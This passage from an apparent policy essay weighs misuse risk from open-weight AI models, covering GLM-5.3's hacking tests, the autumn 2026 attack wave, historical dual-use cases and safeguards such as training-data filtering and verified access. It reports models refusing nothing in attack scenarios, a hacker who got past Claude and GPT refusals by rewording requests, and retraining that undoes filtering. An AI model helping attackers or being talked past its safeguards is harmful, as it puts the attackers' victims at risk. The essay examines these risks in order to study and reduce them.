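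Longer attacks were harder for GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, each requiring a multi-stage attack on a simulated network. The model refused none and completed three at least once (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it trailed those of the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

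In another set of tests, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model was helped by remembering the original code from its training. High scores on public code can therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen. Closed models also benefit from remembering code, so the problem affects measurements of ability more than comparisons between models.

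Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous and that its own products are safe. But Irregular's finding that the model refused nothing is consistent with these results. Fasano and colleagues also report that in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

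The exact bypass rate hardly matters for a determined attacker, because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals. It matters more for people who would give up after one or two refusals, and GLM-5.3 does little to deter them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In October 2026, researchers and software companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that the month became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions a serious flaw called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform programmers use to store and share code. It also cites a report that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

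These events are easy to overinterpret. A disclosure means that someone has found a flaw and made it known, often so that others can fix it. The number of disclosures rises when defenders search harder, even if nobody attacks anything. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before capable AI, so the Binance case is weak evidence of whether AI has made such losses worse.

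Official reports from the following weeks are better evidence of attacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. They used familiar methods but worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

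Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate in October was at least seven times higher. One attack on a supplier can lead many of its customers to report a breach, so attacks may have increased more slowly than reports. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

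The British statement connects the rise to open models most directly, but it also mentions resold access and doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The Japanese figures count all breaches, regardless of the tools the attackers used. Many may have involved AI, but that could mean a hosted model, a stolen access key or an open-weight model. The FBI's warning is likewise about AI-enabled attacks in general.

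GLM-5.3 may have contributed to the rise the British centre described, since its weights came out shortly before it. But other models and agents were improving over the same months, and attackers were already using open tools. In August, while GLM-5.3's weights were still private, researchers at the company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so this attack may not have involved an open-weight model.

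Better evidence may be slow to appear, because an attack using a private copy of an open model leaves no company records. So we would expect to hear more about attacks with closed models even if open models were used in just as many.

### Lambert's argument that the disaster didn't happen

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks the warnings about open models were exaggerated. In a post on 6 October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made people afraid of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and there was little sign that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He accepted that attacks would have increased, but thought existing trends would have sped up without a sudden jump in danger.

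He thought the people who had warned about open models had made a prediction that could now be checked against events. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that if such capabilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers would have had exploits for nearly all software.

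Some of these predictions are harder to test than others. Anthropic's prediction, "could be severe", is compatible with a good outcome. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were discussing a release in April, before Project Glasswing had found its 10,000 vulnerabilities. If the release of GLM-5.3 caused less damage than they expected from an early release of Mythos Preview, one possible reason is that defenders had about 20 weeks to prepare. To support his claim about April, Lambert would need to show that those weeks made little difference.

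When Lambert published his second post on 30 October, the wave of disclosures had begun. He mostly stood by his argument but said he was "nervous about it" and that he wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected a turbulent and expensive period in which the industry would have to change how it works with software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted instability instead of collapse. He still saw an important difference between technology companies working much harder to keep people safe and public infrastructure failing.

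One of his examples shows why a dangerous capability might not lead straight to disaster. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the site and then use the stolen files. At each extra step, the attack could fail or defenders could notice it.

This is a good argument against equating an exploit with a successful attack. It's less reassuring about the future, because AI agents can increasingly help with the other steps too. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and the British centre's description of faster and more persistent attacks suggests that automation was already helping with routine work.

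The statements from November and December came after both posts. They support those who thought the harm was beginning, but they don't describe the disaster Wiblin feared. If good security practice would have stopped nearly all the British attacks, attackers were mostly getting in through weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. That is closer to the acceleration Lambert expected, although it could still do enormous damage if it continues. Lambert based his original argument on little more than a month of evidence, and even three months is a short time for attackers to learn a new tool and for investigators to find out what they did with it.

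### Attackers and defenders with the same models

Most people who downloaded GLM-5.3 probably behaved well, but the absence of a disaster doesn't show that they did, because the damage from hacking also depends on defenders, who had the same models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help investigate a breach that, according to Axios, involved OpenAI's closed models.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts to break into companies each month and 3% succeed, which is 300 break-ins. A new open model then lets them make 30,000 attempts, while defenders use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, which cuts the success rate to 1%. The criminals have tripled their attempts, but there are still 300 break-ins a month, so someone who counted only break-ins might conclude that criminals had shown restraint. If the defenders had been slower and the success rate had stayed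 at 3%, there would have been 900 break-ins.

These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't infer the size of the willing minority from this case. The number of break-ins depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how well the defences work. A rise in attacks also doesn't prove that more people have become willing. Those who were already willing may have become more productive, as we would expect from Baker's remark that their desire had exceeded their skill.

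Defence can also do a lot to limit the harm from hacking. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, and a victim can often restore lost data from a backup. Lambert argues that open models help balance attack and defence, since defenders who couldn't get access to Mythos Preview can use GLM-5.3. Organisations with staff who know how to use such models benefit most. A free model that can find new flaws is of very little use to a small clinic that hasn't installed last year's updates, but it greatly helps people who want to attack the clinic.

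The argument applies less well to harms that people can't repair. No equivalent of a software update can protect everyone from a new biological virus within a day, and a fake intimate image hurts its victim even if a website later removes it. A year without major harm after the release of a capable hacking model would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of releasing an equally capable biology model, even if the same people downloaded both.

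## What earlier dual-use technologies show

AI models that can help with hacking or biology are too new to show how people behave once such help is ordinary. Some older dual-use technologies, where people can use the same knowledge or equipment for good or harm, have longer records. In 1939, a few physicists tried to keep a discovery about uranium secret. More recently, safety has depended partly on the restraint of people who order DNA, rent computer attacks, print guns and fly drones.

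### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938, chemists in Germany found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released more than one new neutron, and enough of those split other nuclei, the reaction would keep growing and release enormous energy. The possibility of a bomb therefore depended partly on how many neutrons each split released, which very few laboratories could measure.

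Leo Szilard had worried about the publication of dangerous results since he thought of the chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, according to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he had in mind then, and some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

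In early 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promised to send a cable if the Americans decided to restrict publication. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed with no cable, the French assumed that the idea of restricting publication had been dropped, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

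The plan Szilard's friends sent to Paris on 31 March was better designed. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing the papers until the danger was clearer. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi disliked the plan but had agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

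The telegrams and letters that Joliot-Curie and Szilard exchanged in April record how the proposal failed. Joliot-Curie called it very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a much weaker and harmless release of neutrons. Joliot-Curie decided to publish anyway. He agreed with the principle but said an agreement could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

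Weart writes that the French also refused because they believed in the international fellowship of science and feared losing both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. None of them wanted to help Hitler, and they were right that a bomb of the kind physicists then imagined, containing tons of natural uranium, was unlikely. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie refused. This is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse in a very small group. Weart found that only the teams in Paris and New York were doing the decisive experiment at the time.

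Secrecy worked better the following year. In 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back. Three findings from that spring stayed unpublished:

- Carbon can slow neutrons enough for a nuclear reactor to work.
- A reactor can produce plutonium, the material in the Nagasaki bomb.
- It is possible to separate enough of the rare form of uranium for an explosion, which led to the Hiroshima bomb.

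The physicists failed to hide that a chain reaction might be possible, but they hid much of what someone would need to know to build a bomb.

The first of these secrets may have affected the German programme. Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and Szilard pressed him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement, probably with impure graphite, and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many. The Germans instead relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's figure might have alerted Bothe to his mistake, though historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, because the German army also had to consider the cost of purifying graphite. Secrecy also drew attention to the American work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must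 be working on a bomb.

War had broken out since the first attempt, so physicists could see whom they were keeping the results from. A committee could now check papers at a few journals instead of relying on each author's judgement. Governments were also starting to fund the work and attach rules to the money, so the restraint that succeeded in 1940 was only partly voluntary.

The closest parallel in AI is developers' decision whether to publish a model's weights. They compete for credit and money as the physicists did, and each can argue that someone else will publish anyway. But the parallel makes AI look safer than it is in one respect, because a person can start using a model the day they download it, while even someone who had read every secret paper on fission would still have needed a huge industrial plant to make a bomb.

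### DNA made to order

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Researchers use the service to develop medicines and vaccines, but someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus. Safety depends on customers not ordering such parts and on companies refusing if they do.

In 2006, a journalist from the *Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA, altered to make it harmless, delivered to a house in London. Three years later, several leading DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and to check who the customer is. An expert reviews any match and may ask what the order is for. The consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that doesn't screen can be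 cheaper and faster, and a malicious customer needs only one such supplier.

Disguised orders can also get past suppliers. In the test Amodei mentions, researchers used simple methods to hide what they were ordering, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped parts of the 1918 influenza virus. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how suppliers would treat an open request, but it is still worrying because a person with bad intentions would presumably disguise their orders too. The researchers didn't build the virus, and a novice who received the same packages would have faced the kind of laboratory work that nearly everyone failed at in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

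Screening customers does little to stop risky work by a qualified scientist with a respectable purpose. In 2018, a Canadian team described how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. The team hoped to develop a better vaccine. Critics said publishing the work made it easier for others to recreate smallpox. A supplier can check that such customers are genuine, but the scientists still decide whether to do the work and publish it.

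AI has made it harder to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that protein-design software could rewrite dangerous proteins in ways that some screening programs missed. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Before publishing, the researchers gave the programs' makers time to fix the weakness, as security researchers do with software flaws.

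Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. US guidance has been voluntary since 2010. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy requiring federally funded scientists to order only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline, so screening was still optional when Amodei wrote about it. British guidance, published in 2024, is also voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

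No attack with mail-order DNA is publicly known, but suppliers' screening of orders has too many gaps to explain much of that. A supplier is like a company that hosts a chatbot, because it sees each request and can refuse it. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory are more like downloaded models. If they become good enough to make long sequences, suppliers will no longer see the orders, and the only checks left will be those built into the machines.

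### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer or website with so much traffic that ordinary users can't reach it. Websites called "booters" sell these attacks to people with no technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Gamers use them to knock opponents offline, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but many customers don't know that. It is also so easy that prevention depends mostly on people choosing not to do it.

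Britain's National Crime Agency tried to strengthen users' voluntary restraint by telling them the law. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts aimed at young people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that these attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets. With attacks on each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the British trend had a slope of 3.2 during 2017 and the American trend 5.3. During the campaign, the British slope fell to −0.1 while the American slope rose to 6.8.

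The comparison isn't perfect. The data recorded only where the victims were, so Collier and colleagues had to assume that attackers mostly chose targets in their own country. The campaign also began just after a British court had sentenced a teenager for his part in a large booter. But that case seems to have reduced attacks on Britain for only about three weeks, too short a time to explain six months without growth.

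Attacks on Britain stayed flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again. The adverts may have deterred people only while the campaign ran. Or they may have persuaded those who saw them, and the later growth may have come from new teenagers who had never seen a warning.

Police forces elsewhere ran similar ad campaigns, with less success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. It found mixed effects and concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. The British result may have been partly luck, or the message may have been more useful when fewer people knew the law.

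Police have also targeted the booters themselves. In December 2022, an international operation seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those running at the time. In May 2023, it seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which it had targeted before. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks what happened next, using four sets of attack records and data on visits to the seized sites.

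| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to come back | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks | No clear effect |

Even the temporary drop may not all be due to the police, because attacks often fall around Christmas.

The booters that came back attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before, evidently because many people didn't bother to look for the new address. Grok's image-making also fell sharply after X began to charge for it. But the number of booter attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new booters or new methods, and that those who remained were fewer but more committed. If a small group makes most of the attacks, deterring casual customers does little to reduce the total.

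PayPal had a similar effect when it closed accounts linked to booters. Collier and colleagues cite research finding that only 11% of customers who had paid vDOS, one of the largest booters, through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested the two men who ran it.

Most customers took few precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's location, and none came through Tor, a network designed for anonymity. This suggests the typical customer either saw nothing wrong or didn't expect trouble. Attitudes seem to have changed since then. In 2018 and 2019, people on a popular hacking forum mostly joked that the British police lacked skill, but after the seizures more of them talked about being arrested. Nearly half of the booters seized in the first wave never came back, and the people behind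 two of them openly gave up and advertised their source code or looked for freelance work.

The business has survived all this. In April 2026, police in 21 countries took down 53 web addresses, arrested four people and sent warnings to more than 75,000 suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Europol, the EU's police agency, had data on more than three million accounts from earlier seizures, so there was about one warning for every 40 accounts. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, which took part in the operation, acknowledged in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* that such services had "continued to proliferate" because they are so easy to use. In September, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, a booter that researchers said had more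 than 550,000 users. They had already seized one of its addresses in 2022 (Greig, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, 2026).

Society can live with this failure because most of the attacks are small. They usually last five to ten minutes and can swamp a home connection, but large websites pay for protection that filters the traffic. Some attacks are more serious. Mirai was a program that took over poorly secured devices and used them to flood targets. In September 2016, Mirai's author published its code on a hacking forum, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, someone used Mirai to attack a company that ran part of the internet's address system, and Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unavailable. The author couldn't take the code back, just as a developer can't take back a model's weights after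 releasing them.

Booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, are a good guide to AI misuse that is cheap, mildly harmful and easy to excuse, such as making fake nudes or sending spam. Enforcement will probably be harder with open-weight models than it has been with booters. A booter has to keep servers running and advertise an address that customers can find, and police can seize both. An online service that sells access to safety-stripped models has to do the same, but a model already on someone's laptop needs neither a server nor an advertised address.

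### 3D-printed guns

In May 2013, an American group called Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days before the US government told the group to remove them, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. From then on, anyone with the files and a 3D printer could decide whether to make one.

For several years, printed guns seemed to have little effect. The Liberator fired one shot at a time and could break when fired, and an American criminal could get a better gun more easily. The designs then improved, and in 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for a semi-automatic weapon for people in countries where they couldn't buy gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar later used it against the military government. Police in 20 US cities recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in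 2024, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group.

That is roughly a tenfold rise, though police have also become better at recognising printed guns, and the numbers are still tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of guns that American police trace each year. American figures for "ghost guns", which have no serial number, can exaggerate the problem. Police recovered about 19,000 suspected ghost guns in 2021, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2016, but many came from kits of nearly finished parts rather than printers. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats many of these kits as firearms, so their sellers must add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. A similar rule would be much harder to enforce for a file that people share for free.

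Ammunition is the main physical obstacle to using a 3D-printed gun. Nobody can print a working cartridge on a home printer, and in countries such as Britain people need a licence to buy ammunition. American buyers face far fewer restrictions. Making a reliable gun also takes skill and testing. In 2019, a man attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle with homemade guns, some of which had printed parts, and wrote that he wanted to show what such weapons could do. The guns jammed repeatedly and he couldn't get through the synagogue's door, but he killed two people nearby.

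Some governments have made it illegal to possess the files for 3D-printed guns, as the Australian state of New South Wales did in 2015. Britain's new offence of possessing AI tools made to generate child abuse images is similar. Such laws probably deter hobbyists more than people who are already planning a murder.

The history of printed guns suggests that download counts are a poor guide to harm. The 100,000 downloads in 2013 did not lead to a wave of shootings in the years that followed, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the files were harmless, because better designs came later. Open-weight models could also go through a long quiet period while the tools are poor, but AI models are improving much faster than printed guns did, and purely digital crimes don't require a physical supply comparable to ammunition.

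### Drones and DJI's flight blocks

Drones are the only one of these technologies where a company removed a working safeguard and left the decision to users. For years, DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, programmed its drones not to fly near places such as airports and prisons unless the pilot got permission. In January 2025, it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It had already made a similar change in several European countries.

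DJI argued that pilots should be responsible for where they fly, and that the authorities could now identify drones because the US requires most of them to broadcast an identifying signal. American regulators had never required DJI to block flights, so the blocks had always depended on the company's own restraint, and it was free to drop them when they became a nuisance to customers. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change could have a very large effect, especially on pilots who knew little about airspace rules.

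An accident a few days before the announcement illustrates his concern. A man flew his drone towards a wildfire in Los Angeles to look at the damage, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane, putting the plane out of service for several days. He doesn't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. A warning might make someone like him turn back, but only if he reads it. People who use AI agents approve most of the requests they see.

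The figures don't show whether the change made flying more dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration recorded 411 reports of drones near airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than in the same months of 2024. But people owned more drones by then, and mysterious lights over New Jersey in late 2024 had led people across the country to watch for drones. Pilots also mistake birds and balloons for drones, and the reports rarely identify the maker. DJI's customers received the change only as they updated their software, so the reports can't be divided cleanly into before and after. A better test would compare DJI's drones with other makes over the same period, but nobody appears to have published one.

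Many drones flew illegally even before DJI removed its blocks in January 2025. America's National Football League counted 2,845 drones that broke flight restrictions around its games in the 2023 season. Some of the pilots may have used other makes or unlocked the area, and the blocks may not have covered some stadiums. Any increase since January 2025 would therefore add to a large number of incursions that the blocks had failed to prevent.

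AI companies can likewise loosen safeguards that no law requires, and competition gives them a reason to. A hosted model is easier to study, though, because the company can record what users asked before and after a change. It could also keep the old safeguard for a random group of users for a few weeks, to separate the effect of the change from that of other events at the time.

### What the five cases have in common with AI

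These technologies required restraint from very different numbers of people, and a person who didn't hold back could do very different amounts of harm.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | What one unrestrained person could do | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research | A few laboratories | Publish a result that others could use | Separating uranium or making plutonium |
| DNA synthesis | Suppliers and their customers | Obtain genetic material, but not a finished virus | Laboratory skill |
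| Denial-of-service attacks | Anyone with a few dollars | Knock a home or small website offline | Defences bought by the victim |
| 3D-printed guns | Anyone with a printer and the files | Shoot people | Ammunition, and skill at making a reliable gun |
| Drones | Drone owners | Disrupt an airport or damage an aircraft | Limited range and carrying capacity |

Restraint was most effective among the physicists of 1940, who were few, knew one another, shared an enemy and published through a handful of journals, though even they had failed at it a year earlier. The developers of the most capable AI models are also few, so agreements between them may be possible, but they work in rival countries and don't share an enemy. Nothing in these cases suggests that millions of ordinary users could keep such an agreement. Warnings and small obstacles sometimes influenced the public, but only partly, and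 the effect often wore off.

Physical obstacles to misuse have lasted longer than secrecy. Much of the science behind nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but states still find it hard to obtain fissile material. Printed guns need ammunition, and making a virus requires laboratory skills. Denial-of-service attacks have no such obstacle, and they became a mass-market product. AI-assisted hacking and fake images are more like these attacks, while AI-assisted biology is closer to DNA synthesis, at least while the laboratory work remains difficult.

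Most of the attacks that booters sell are a nuisance, so police can count a one-third drop lasting six weeks as progress. That would be far from enough if a single attack could start an epidemic. The records on booters and drones therefore help us estimate how many people will break an easy rule, but we can't conclude from them that a similar level of rule-breaking would be safe with a more dangerous tool.

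A capable AI model also combines features that were separate in these cases. It spreads like a gun file, is as easy to use as a booter, and may help with work that used to require an expert. A gun file contains only a gun design, while the same model can help one person write a novel and another break into a hospital's computers. Regulators could restrict ammunition without affecting most other activities, but AI has no single ingredient that only harmful users need.

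Hindsight also distorts historical comparisons. People remember Szilard because he was right about the bomb. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study of whether he succeeded in reducing the danger, as admirers have claimed, and whether his story has lessons for AI. Scientists who called for secrecy about discoveries that turned out to be harmless rarely get such detailed study. Looking only at the warnings that came true would lead us to put too much trust in the next one.

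Researchers also tend to study technologies that caused trouble and to overlook those like matches, kitchen knives and rat poison, which nearly everyone can buy and very few people use to kill. Leaving out such cases makes the public look less restrained than it is. The largest harms create the opposite bias. No technology has yet let one person destroy a civilisation, but if one had, nobody would have survived to study it.

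## Controls that do not depend on the user

Developers, hosting sites, lawmakers and the likely victims of attacks can all reduce harm without relying on users' restraint, even though AI has no scarce ingredient for governments to control. Many of these measures are themselves voluntary, but they depend on the restraint of a much smaller number of companies instead of millions of users. Companies are easier to regulate than users, but they also have commercial reasons to refuse these measures.

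### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Removing a model's refusals is useful to an attacker because the model still has the knowledge that the refusals withheld. A developer can avoid this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues point out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Its filter first searched each document for words on a long list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. In the two-stage version, a small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then decided which of the remaining documents to discard. The strictest version skipped this second check and discarded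 all of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models scored low on questions about the excluded biology but matched the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text.

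That is a large improvement on other safeguards, but the attack still needs far less data than the original training, which used 550 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes less than a day on one high-end AI chip, so computing costs alone would not stop a determined attacker. Collecting enough accurate text and judging whether the retrained model's answers are right would probably be harder, especially for a novice.

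The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped. But none of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers trained the unfiltered version only until it got half of the four-option questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from general biology.

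*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. The researchers removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

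| Model size (parameters) | Filtering only | Filtering, with removal of remaining knowledge after training | Filtering, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

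In the largest model, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the leading models are hundreds of times larger, though nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.6 million words, or fewer than 20 ordinary books. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject they were meant to retain.

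Filtering alone looks far weaker in this experiment than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it resisted an attack with 300 million tokens. The two studies measured different things, and a model can learn to predict the general style and content of medical papers without learning the answers to particular questions. Neither study tested whether a person could do anything dangerous with the retrained models.

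Developers already use filtering for some biological design tools. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. But the paper cites research in which further training on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, so filtering protects best when the excluded material is hard to obtain.

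Filtering is much better suited to specialist knowledge than to general skills. Programmers need to understand how software fails in order to write it safely, so a model that knew nothing about security flaws would be worse at programming as well as hacking. Fraud and harassment require hardly any specialist knowledge. Where filtering does work, it takes a useful tool away from virologists and students as well as attackers, and it has no effect on models people have already downloaded.

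Safeguards also depend on developers' willingness to use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the French company Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes requiring developers to test how well a model's safeguards resist removal before they publish its weights. All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues altered would presumably have failed a strict version of this test.

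### Checking who gets access

A company that keeps its model's weights private can check people before letting them use its most dangerous abilities. Uren describes a case that shows why a chatbot can't check people by itself. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help hack at least 14 companies. He said he had permission to test their security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

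The hacker's requests looked like those of a real security tester, and the models could not check his story. Under verified access, a company asks for evidence of who someone is and what work they do before it unlocks sensitive abilities. He had left his CV on the computer he used for the attack, so he might have struggled to pass as an established security professional.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing strictly limits access to the company's strongest hacking models to organisations it selects. OpenAI launched a broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their staff. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing it, but this protected people for only two weeks.

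In the earlier example of a million users, ten of them willing to cause a catastrophe and each with a 20% chance of success, the risk was 89%. If a company gave access to only 10,000 of them, chosen at random, there would be about a 10% chance that the group included a willing person, and the risk would fall to about 2%. Choosing users through good checks should lower the risk further. But the benefit lasts only until an equally capable open-weight model appears, which took about 20 weeks for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

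Verified users can also do harm. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins would have passed most checks, because his respectable job gave him good reasons to work with anthrax. Anyone who steals a verified company's access key gets the company's privileges, and an employee can resell access.

The checks also exclude many people who would use the model well. A hobbyist who finds bugs in free software may have no employer to vouch for her, and a small hospital may never hear of the scheme. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models to citizens in June 2026, the rule would have shut out foreign defenders, including those who maintain software that Americans use. The AI developer chooses which companies get early access, and those companies gain an advantage over their rivals.

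### Duties on hosting sites and model services

Hugging Face mostly applies its own rules to the models people upload, and has done so unevenly. A law could require hosting sites to do more. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires them to accept reports of illegal content, and a site that ignores a valid report can lose its protection from liability. But in most places a text model that never refuses isn't illegal, so there is often nothing to report.

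A more modest duty would be to check uploaders' identities. As a precedent, Uren reports that from September 2026, Android apps on Google Play and six other stores would have to come from verified accounts. A similar rule for AI models would affect few people at first, because a few uploaders account for most downloads of modified models. Some of those uploaders might stop if they had to give their names.

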